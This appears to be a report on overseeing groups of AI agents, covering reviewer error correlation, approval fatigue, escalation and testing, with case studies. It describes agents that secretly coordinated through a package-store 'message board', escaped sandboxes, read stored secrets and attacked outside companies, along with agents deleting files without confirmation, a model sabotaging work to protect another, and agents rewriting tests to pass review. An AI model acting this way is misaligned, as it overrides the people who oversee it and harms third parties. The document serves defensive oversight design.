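Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction m of bad actions. If their misses are independent, they both miss m². If the same actions tend to fool both reviewers, the fraction is higher. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if knowing that one missed an action doesn't help to predict whether the other did, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. Then:

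P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

This follows from the definition of correlation. ρ is the amount by which the joint probability exceeds m², divided by the variance m(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad actions, both miss 1 per cent when their misses are independent and 5.5 per cent when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. That correlation reduces the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches from nine in ten to fewer than half.

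A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If the first reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad actions, a second that independently misses 20 per cent leaves only 2 per cent uncaught (0.1 × 0.2), compared with the 5.5 per cent left by one that misses 10 per cent but tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Adding more reviewers of the same type may achieve almost nothing. Suppose every copy of a model misses the same 5 per cent of bad actions, and each copy independently misses 5 per cent of the rest. One copy misses about 10 per cent in total, two together miss 5.2 per cent, and ten together miss 5.0 per cent.

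Reviewers with different blind spots also raise different false alarms, so if either can block an action, they stop more sound actions than reviewers who share blind spots. If each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound actions, two independent reviewers refuse 9.75 per cent between them, compared with about 7.4 per cent if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

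*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

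That 60 per cent figure is not a substitute for ρ. A reviewer that only approves or refuses can be wrong about a bad action only by approving it, so two reviewers that both fail will always agree. The relevant figure is how often both fail on the same action.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this more directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two reviewers in the example above, with m at 10 per cent, would both miss 4.5 per cent of bad actions.

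Kohli also estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models whose errors have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 per cent of the time, so full agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks.

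A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted. An overseer who lets the majority decide may therefore miss a problem that only one reviewer noticed.

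The exact figures should not be applied to agents' actions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement on wrong answers depends partly on how tempting a particular wrong answer is. Two reviewers may agree on most tasks but differ on whether an agent may use a password it has found, or they may agree about the password and differ on most tasks. A company needs to measure the correlation between its reviewers on the kind of action they will judge.

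Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Using more capable reviewers may therefore reduce m but raise ρ.

### When the reviewer resembles the author

Models are often lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as changing code or leaking confidential documents by email. The action appeared either in a new conversation, submitted by a user for review, or as the model's own previous reply, which the user then asked it to rate.

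In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a hidden malicious instruction when the change was presented as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them. In another test, a model had a 99 per cent chance of rating a working code change above a broken one in a new conversation, and an 89 per cent chance when it wrote and rated the change in the same reply.

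Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its review, so hiding the author's name is a weak safeguard. Starting the review in a new conversation is easy and works better. Giving the model more time to reason did not consistently help. Khullar and colleagues also found that models were much less lenient towards other models' work, so a company that tests its reviewer on ready-made examples could easily overrate the reviewer.

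A new conversation won't help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise its mistake. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself. For a model that accepts 20 per cent of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting 37 to 68 per cent of its own.

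Models are also lenient when judging models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 others without showing the judges the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The judges still favoured similar models after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

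The reviewer's ability relative to the author's also matters. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked steps in difficult mathematics. All three found errors more easily in the weakest model's answers than in those of the stronger two. The weakest model marked nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so a model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to find. A much weaker model is a poor reviewer for an agent, even if the two have different makers.

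Rank and loyalty can also sway a reviewer. The arbiter in Mao and colleagues' debates was more likely to accept dangerous advice from an advocate with a senior title, and the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes sabotaged their work to protect another model. Neither experiment tested routine approvals, but both give some reason to keep reviewers from seeing the author's rank or what will happen to the author if the work fails.

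Even unrelated models will make the same error if they rely on the same faulty source. In the AI Village episode, any reviewer that took the empty file as evidence would have confirmed that the contact list existed. Reid and colleagues note that the false belief spread even though the agents came from several companies. They recommend marking which shared files someone has verified. Similarly, a reviewer that works from the author's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

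### What mixed models add

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote a piece of work with reviews by models from other companies. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent.

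The reviewers' misses were still correlated. The same-model reviewer missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They had 65 misses in common, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. These counts give a ρ of about 0.31.

The gain may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from it being a different model from the original. On the 29 pieces that allow comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4 per cent of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A smaller outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors than the original model did in a new session. Asking the original model to review the work again in the same session made its reviews worse.

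False alarms were common. Only about three in ten findings from each reviewer in the mixed pair matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real faults that were already there. Outside models also flagged real tools and features as non-existent, apparently because their training had not covered them. An agent that receives mostly doubtful objections may learn to dismiss them all, including the good ones.

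Song acknowledges problems with the data, including missing raw output for the same-model reviews. In the main comparison, two-thirds of the reviews by the original model were in English, while the answer key was in Korean. The scoring program relied partly on matching keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings in those reviews, which would exaggerate the benefit of mixing models. The experiment supports using a capable reviewer from another company, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. It also concerned mistakes in finished work, and a reviewer that is good at finding those may not be good at noticing that nobody authorised an action.

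### Approval by people

People also miss a great deal, so adding human reviewers may not fix the blind spots that models share. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers act as reviewers for an agent. Each volunteer used one of four review screens and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused | Median time |
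|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a description, roughly what many approval prompts offer, did slightly worse than a coin toss on bad requests. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the exact command contributed about as much as the restriction and the log together. Stating the combined effect (for example, that the attachment contained raw invoice rows) seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be chance. Stating the effect made no difference for violations that ran through several intermediate steps, where people approved seven out of 30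 bad requests with each of the two fuller screens.

These volunteers knew little about the work, and half the requests they saw were bad. Professional reviewers would probably know more, but a much smaller share of the requests they saw would be bad. If one request in 1,000 were bad and reviewers refused at the rates in the table's last row, then for every 1,000 requests they would refuse about 142 sound ones and an average of 0.76 bad ones. Only about one refusal in 190 would be justified. Reviewers who find that their objections are almost always mistaken will probably start approving everything.

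Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use researchers' existing term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention. Agents repeatedly ask for permission, often while users are busy with something else, and users stop reading what they approve. Close reading is unrealistic anyway because there is so much material. Even the investigators of the July attack had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

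Even alert reviewers can also misplace their trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers relied on a coding agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent that rewrites the tests would easily get past such a reviewer. People also tend to accept a system's recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

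Reviewers may get worse at their job the longer they use an automated system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with agents, and recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation. They explain how oversight can decay, but don't report how often users approve harmful actions by agents.

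A person also isn't an independent reviewer if a program chooses what they see. A violation that the monitor misses won't appear on the screen, so the person will probably miss it too. Linking each statement of an action's combined effect to the log entries behind it lets a reviewer check the statement. However, the volunteer study didn't test whether people would catch a false statement, because every statement in it was correct.

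### Which actions need a person

The main argument for automated review is that it can check everything to the same standard. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that took a median of 24 milliseconds per check. When it could block actions, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and another did so in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

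On the separate test of 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, blocking every action the monitor judged a violation or "unknown" would have stopped 94 per cent of the violations and 6 per cent of the harmless actions. The volunteers with the best screen refused 76 per cent of violations and 14 per cent of harmless actions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases and the monitor had complete records and clear instructions. When the researchers used attacks designed to evade the monitor, it detected only 75 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

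Automated review also depends on someone having written down the limits. A program can check a rule such as "summary totals only" against a file's history, but it cannot do much with an instruction such as "do what it takes to keep this customer". A language model may interpret that instruction as broadly as the agent did.

Some people can grant permission, an advantage that accuracy figures do not measure. A reviewer agent can report that a third credit would exceed the cap, but only the finance director can decide that this customer justifies exceeding it. Her approval changes what is authorised, which an agent's approval cannot do unless a principal has given it that power. This is a reason to send requests to a person with the authority to grant them, rather than to whichever user is using the system at the time. That person should also not be the one whose results the action would improve.

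Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review any action that is irreversible or unfamiliar, is likely to have a large effect, or reaches outside the organisation. Saving a draft or running a program in an isolated test area would need no human approval. A fixed program can enforce payment caps and lists of permitted servers. Reviewer agents are better suited to work that needs judgement and can still be corrected, such as code before its release. For that work, it makes sense to use a capable model from another company in a new conversation.

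An agent should wait for a person's decision before it deletes the only copy of a database, uses a credential that it found rather than received, or contacts an outside organisation in a new way. An "unknown" verdict should also go to a person, with a plain statement of what is missing from the record. An automated check should still come first and reject clear violations, so that the person has fewer requests to review.

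People who are sent only the hard cases lose touch with ordinary work, so Reid and colleagues propose that people keep making some of the routine decisions to maintain their skills. They also want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access and reverse its actions where possible. Without these powers, a reviewer who realizes at the tenth request that approving the previous nine was a mistake can only refuse the tenth.

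## Escalation from a warning sign to a decision to stop

The first person to notice a warning sign is often an engineer on call or a reviewer with a narrow task, who may have no authority to stop the work. An escalation procedure alerts someone who has that authority but may not know that anything is wrong, while there is still time to act. On three occasions before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw signs of what the company's agents were doing, and each time the agents carried on or soon resumed.

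### The parts of an escalation procedure

The phone company whose three agents gave one customer $135 in credits could have prevented the excess by escalating any request that would take a customer above the $100 yearly cap. The request would go to the finance director, who alone can lift the cap, and would bypass the retention manager, whose figures improve if the customer stays. The director would have until the end of the next working day to decide. Meanwhile, the agents would pay nothing more to that customer but would continue their other work. If she didn't answer, the request would pass to a deputy with the same power, and if he didn't answer either, the agents would refuse the credit. They could offer that customer credits again only after someone had checked the running total.

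Naming one person to handle a warning matters because otherwise everyone on a team can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The deadline for deciding whether to stop the agents should depend on how fast they can do damage, which may be much faster than the company usually makes decisions.

Stopping an agent immediately isn't always safe. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases could leave both incomplete. The company has to plan a safe way to stop beforehand, such as having the agent finish the current record and then wait. For a group, the plan also has to cover shared files and passwords, because any other agent with a copy of a paused agent's login can still use it.

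The procedure also needs a rule for restarting, since pressure to resume begins as soon as work stops. The rule should name the person who approves the restart and the evidence they need to see. Evidence that the agents have stopped looking for ways out of a sandbox is stronger than evidence that engineers have closed one of them.

### Signs that appear only across a group

An agent that creates an oddly named folder in a package store looks like a minor glitch when watched alone, but the same behaviour across hundreds of agents is much easier to recognise. On 20 July OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that had served as the main message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, it held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the prefix agents used for messages, and fewer than 5 per cent of the rest looked like ordinary use. A count of new folders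 per hour would probably have exposed the board without anyone reading a message.

Contact between agents that should be isolated needs no threshold, because any contact is too much. It also tends to show in the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

One action on its own can look like noise, so an alarm for a burst of similar actions needs a threshold. Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently tries to reach a blocked website about once in 1,000 hours, for an average of 1.2 attempts per hour across the group. An alarm set at five or more attempts in an hour would go off by chance about once every five days, but one set at ten or more would do so only about once in 200 years.

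However, copies of one model don't act independently, and a burst can have an innocent cause. If a package server fails, every agent that needs it may start trying other addresses in the same minute. A burst is a good reason to look for a common cause, but it doesn't prove that the agents are coordinating.

If each agent has its own credential, one that turns up in two separate runs is another warning sign, because it shows that agents are sharing it. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential, so many agents using it at once looked normal.

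### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

The first warning that people are known to have seen came around 26 May, when OpenAI says an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. Agents used Artifactory to reach another outside service on 4 June, so any action the team took had not blocked that route.

On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Although the responders had the essential facts, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

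OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an attack on a nearby server may have looked like the test working as intended. Stopping the run that day would still have been useful because, although agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before, the first confirmed case of them running their own plug-ins there was on 29 June.

The next warning came when the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning. They had acted quickly on the part of the problem they recognised, a software flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer, the same day. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although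 one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June.

When the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the repairs had addressed how the agents got in. OpenAI mentions no check on whether the agents would look for another way in. Its timeline, compiled later, lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service at about 13:00 on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July.

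On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent that tried to reach the internet directly, and the agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. A blocked attempt is a warning sign, but OpenAI records no response to this one.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. At 12:03 on 19 July, an alert about unusual requests linked to Artifactory led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, gained full control of a server and created an administrator account.

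Stopping everything took another ten days. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work using the research model and closely related models. It stopped training the model on 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down one more version that was still running. An organisation without a complete list of its running agents can't stop them all quickly.

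Better detection would have helped on 8 July, but in May and June OpenAI's staff did detect the behaviour. The May sighting didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents, and the people who understood the June alert didn't treat it as a reason to stop.

### What OpenAI changed

Under the plan OpenAI published in August, the company is extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued even though the responders knew the alert was real.

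Together these steps should take about an hour. On 19 July, a pause by 13:03 would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. An hour would have been too slow early on 11 July, when agents extracted Hugging Face's internal credentials at 04:38 and posted them on the board at 05:04. An alarm that takes an hour to act on can't prevent damage that takes 26 minutes, so actions that can cause such damage need a check beforehand.

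OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. By contrast, under the agents' 40-second veto window, the action went ahead if nobody objected. Other new tools will let staff halt every run of a given type at once, which would have shortened the search for remaining copies in late July.

A new protocol will list behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. The team that saw the message board in May would presumably have had to report it under this rule. The protocol will also specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outside organisations and approve a restart, but OpenAI's plan does not name these people.

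Much of this was still under development in August. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the new alerts go off, how many are false or how quickly staff respond. It applied the new monitoring to the incident afterwards and claims that it would have caught the July agents. This doesn't show what staff would have done when they were paged, and an alert did reach them on 27 June.

### Whether agents raise the alarm themselves

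Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to tell a person what was happening or considered doing so. They found none that tried and between three and six that considered it.

The few agents that considered reporting a problem had practical reasons for not doing so. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious breach at Hugging Face but wrote, "We can notify? No user." None of them looked for a way to report. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. One agent that saw a private key in the logs called for urgent containment on the board, escalating the problem to the group that had probably caused it.

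This finding is strong evidence that agents seldom think of warning people when nobody has told them to or shown them how. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do if they had an address to write to. The search also relied on an AI agent, which may have missed some cases.

An agent may not wait for an answer even when it has someone to ask. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, each working alone, in 1,072 simulated jobs with limits on what the agent was allowed to do. Another model played a user who pressed the agent to cross those limits. On average, a judging model rated 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe. The rate was below 10 per cent for two Claude models and above 80 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

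In one job, an agent had to prepare the next status update for a building permit. It received a summary that listed every inspection as complete, but the original records showed that a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding and that the supervisor had not yet confirmed the closure. The user kept mentioning the deadline and said that any mismatch could be corrected later. The agent looked at the records, reported no discrepancy and closed the permit without waiting for the supervisor's approval.

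In another job, the user told a file-management agent that time was short and not to get stuck confirming each item. The agent deleted a batch of files, although its rules required explicit confirmation for the exact files. One could argue that the user had given permission, and people disagree about such cases. When pairs of human annotators judged whether 160 runs were safe, the two annotators agreed only 80 per cent of the time.

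Jia and colleagues examined 170 of the unsafe runs more closely. In 79, the agent broke a limit on its authority or a requirement for confirmation. In 93, the agent took its first unsafe step within its first two turns, which leaves little time for anyone to notice and intervene. Telling agents that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited made most models safer, but helped less when the danger came from misleading information.

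Several of these models are old, and newer ones may wait for approval more reliably. Even so, a company shouldn't rely on the agent to wait. It can block the tool that deletes the files or closes the permit until the tool receives the approval, so the agent can't go ahead when nobody replies or when a user pressures it.

### A way to report that a task is impossible

The main message board began with PHASEONE10841's request for help, which was in effect a report of an impossible task. A person who received that message could have checked the task and withdrawn it, but the message went to other agents with similar problems.

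The agents also had no permitted way to finish. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions allowed only the intended flaw and warned agents that they would fail if they used any other approach. A better test would accept it as a valid result when an agent reports, with reasons, that the task can't be done.

The reward for such a report needs to be set carefully. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, failing earns nothing and a report earns r points. An agent that estimates its chance of success as p expects to score more by reporting whenever r is greater than p. If r is zero, it never has a reason to report. If r is 0.3, it will give up on every task where it estimates its chance of success at less than 30 per cent, including many that are hard but solvable.

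Rewarding only correct reports reduces this problem. If the agent believes the task is impossible with probability q, it expects a report to earn r × q points on average. With r at 0.3, an agent that is 90 per cent sure the task is impossible and sees a 5 per cent chance of solving it expects 0.27 points from reporting and 0.05 from carrying on, so it reports. An agent that is only 10 per cent sure and sees a 20 per cent chance of success expects 0.03 points from reporting and 0.2 from carrying on, so it carries on.

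Someone still has to find out which reports are correct, and ExploitGym often couldn't determine whether a flaw was usable. Independent reports from several agents with the same task would be useful evidence, although copies of one model may make the same mistake. Rewarding reports also works only if cheating seldom succeeds, because an agent that expects to get away with cheating half the time will prefer it to a report worth 0.27.

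Nobody has tested whether the July agents would have used such an option. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, but the agents in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* behaved more safely once they knew they could quit. Whatever the reward, agents should be able to write to the reporting channel but not read one another's reports, or it will become another message board.

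Some agents will report too much. Jia and colleagues measured how often agents refused or stopped when they could have continued safely. Across the 12 models, those with lower unsafe rates tended to get further with their tasks (the rank correlation between unsafe rate and completion was −0.85), so safe behaviour didn't generally come from doing less work. But models with similarly low unsafe rates differed substantially in how often they stopped unnecessarily, so a company has to measure that separately.

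A mistaken report can also do harm. An agent might accuse another of stealing data without knowing that the other had permission. An agent that emails a newspaper about its suspicions has itself taken an unsanctioned risk. Reports should therefore go to a named person inside the organisation and point to evidence that the person can check, such as a log entry. That person should not belong to the team whose results depend on the agents.

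### Forty reviewers and a thousand false alarms

Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used the July board, each send human reviewers one request an hour, and each request takes two minutes to review. Those requests would take 2,400 minutes to review every hour, enough to occupy 40 reviewers without a break. Covering every hour of the week would take 168 staff working 40 hours a week each. Even that is too few, because requests don't arrive evenly and a team with no spare time falls behind whenever several arrive at once. Keeping reviewers busy only 80 per cent of the time would require 50 on duty at any given time.

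Sorting requests into tiers reduces the load on reviewers. If fixed rules can settle nine requests in ten, four busy reviewers can handle the rest, but a mistake in a rule can affect up to 1,080 requests an hour before anyone sees it. Grouping similar requests also helps. If all 1,200 agents were reporting impossible tasks, and there were only 200 such tasks, people would need to examine only 200 reports and would see at once that the test was faulty.

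Alerts from automated monitoring have a different problem. Harmful actions are rare, so most alerts can be false. If 10 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

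A second, slower check can filter the alerts before they reach a person. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and removes 95 per cent of the false ones. Alternatively, a program can group alerts with the same cause. Suppose the false alerts come from 50 recurring causes, each true alert has its own cause, and a person needs ten minutes for a group and two minutes for a single alert.

| How alerts reach a person | Cases to review | Harmful actions among them | Time needed |
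|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert separately | 1,009 | 9 | 34 hours |
| After a second check | 58 | 8.1 | 2 hours |
| Grouped by cause | 59 | 9 | 10 hours |

The second check saves the most time but raises the expected number of harmful actions that nobody reviews from 1 to 1.9 out of 10. It will also remove fewer false alerts if it tends to make the same mistakes as the detector. Grouping loses no true alerts as long as the program groups them correctly, but if it puts a true alert in with a familiar false alarm, a reviewer may dismiss both.

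Automatic pauses limit the damage an agent can do while an alert waits for a person to review it. If each of the 1,009 alerts pauses an agent for 30 minutes, the agents lose about 500 hours of working time, nearly all of it unnecessarily. Pausing only after the second check cuts this to 29 hours, but the agents keep working until that check is complete. A pause may also hold up other agents that depend on the paused one, and it can't retract anything the agent has already shared.

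Automatic pauses are best reserved for signs with few innocent explanations, such as contact between isolated agents, while weaker signs go to a slower review. But a weak sign may be the first evidence of something serious. A port sweep by an agent in a hacking test, for example, could easily be sent to the slower review. Anyone who connected the June sweep with the message board seen in May would have had more reason to worry, so alerts should also be grouped by the service involved, not only by type.

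OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff can rule out a real problem also depends on severe alerts being rare. If those alerts were as unreliable as the detector in this example, staff would either pause work constantly or learn to declare alerts false without much investigation.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the rules for an agent depend on what it does, where it is used and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that handles refunds is usually subject only to transparency and data-protection rules. The phone company's agents would therefore probably not be subject to the stricter rules.

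Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes being able to halt it in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

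Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Reports made within these deadlines help authorities learn from incidents, but they can come far too late to stop agents that can take over several groups of servers in 13 hours.

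Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so its high-risk rules would not have covered OpenAI's July tests of a research model it never meant to release.

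## How oversight of agent groups is tested

A company that gives its agents a veto, a reviewer or an escalation procedure needs to know whether the group then does less unauthorised harm, and how much less ordinary work it gets done. Methods for measuring this are immature. Reid and colleagues list the evaluation of multi-agent systems among the gaps that their recommended controls depend on closing. Much of the evidence from real incidents is indirect. It comes from a test that was meant to measure something else and went wrong, a monitoring system that OpenAI ran on old records, and an investigation after the event.

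### What to measure

A test that scored each of the phone company's three agents separately would find nothing wrong, because every $45 credit was within the limit of the agent that paid it. The test has to add up each customer's credits and check whether the finance director approved every total above $100. It should take those totals from the payment system, since the agents' own reports may be wrong.

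Testers should count attempts as well as completed breaches. If no agent ever tries to pay a third credit, testers can't tell from the absence of breaches whether the cross-check meant to block that payment works.

Tests of oversight also have to time the response from the agents' first unauthorised step, because timing it from the first alert can make a slow response look fast. In July 2026, agents in a hacking test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. But the agents had begun on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, so it took about three days from the first breach to stop them all.

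To measure false stops, a test needs to include permitted actions that look like forbidden ones, such as a third credit that the finance director has already approved. It also needs to report more than the typical delay. If a reviewer answers 95 of 100 requests in one second each and the other five the next morning, its median delay is one second, but other agents may wait overnight for those five answers.

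Finally, tests should count the useful work completed without a breach, because a reviewer that refuses everything prevents every breach. For example, suppose two versions of a cross-check are each tried on 100 tasks. With the first, five breaches get through and the group completes 80 tasks. With the stricter version, one breach gets through and the group completes 30. The stricter version prevents four more breaches, but the group completes 50 fewer tasks, so it is better only if a breach does more damage than 12.5 completed tasks are worth. The principal has to make that judgement, because the test supplies only the counts.

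### A fair comparison

To find out what one mechanism does, testers have to run the same tasks with and without it and change nothing else. OpenAI reports a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure, but it changed the agents' instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. In their experiment on dissent, Mansuri and colleagues isolated the cause better by directly controlling how often agents hid their disagreement.

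A reviewer's presence may also change how agents behave. Agents that must wait for approval may reconsider, or may act differently because they expect someone to read the request. Testers can separate these effects from the effect of the reviewer's judgement by also running the test with a dummy reviewer that waits as long as the real one and then approves everything.

Each oversight mechanism needs to be tested on both single agents and groups. If a reviewer cuts the breach rate from 4 to 2 per cent for agents working alone, and from 20 to 15 per cent for groups, it prevents half of the single agents' breaches but only a quarter of the groups'. A company that tested the reviewer only on single agents would overestimate the share of group breaches it prevents.

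Tests of agent groups need two comparisons. One is the same number of agents with no contact between them, which shows how many breaches result from the number of agents alone. The other is a single agent with the whole group's budget, which shows the effect of extra time and computing power without other agents. If connected agents commit more breaches than either, contact between them is probably responsible.

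Agents that can easily finish a task by permitted means have little reason to exceed their authority, so tests need tasks that give them one. A good set would contain several versions of each task. In one, the permitted route is blocked and a forbidden shortcut works. In another, both work. In a third, the principal has authorised the shortcut, so a reviewer that stops it has made a mistake. Testers must also know which tasks are impossible, which ExploitGym's makers did not. Testers can also build tasks around organisation-wide rules that may take several agents to break, such as the phone company's yearly cap on credits.

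AISI came close to running such a comparison by accident. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. In others, the agent exceeded its limits even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution, so this behaviour does not require an impossible task. It is unclear how much an impossible task raises the risk, because AISI did not assign the faulty prompts at random.

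Tests that tempt agents to attack should not give them access to real targets. Both of the main incidents described here began as tests and put people at risk who had not agreed to take part. Tests can instead include copies of outside services that record what agents try to do to them.

### Why 1,200 agents can count as two

Agents in one group read the same messages and react to the same events, so their decisions are not independent. If one agent finds a working password and shares it, hundreds may use it to break in. Counting these break-ins as hundreds of separate trials would make the test's result look far more certain than it is.

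Let n be the total number of agents, m the number in each group and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group. If all the agents were independent, the variance of their average outcome would be the variance for one agent divided by n. The correlation of each agent with the m − 1 others in its group multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The test is therefore only as informative as one with this many independent agents:

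effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Kohli used the same formula to count the independent votes on a panel. The result for 1,200 agents depends heavily on how testers divide them.

| Arrangement of 1,200 agents | Effective sample if ρ is 0.1 | Effective sample if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,200 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 groups of 100 | 110 | 24 |
| 120 groups of 10 | 632 | 218 |

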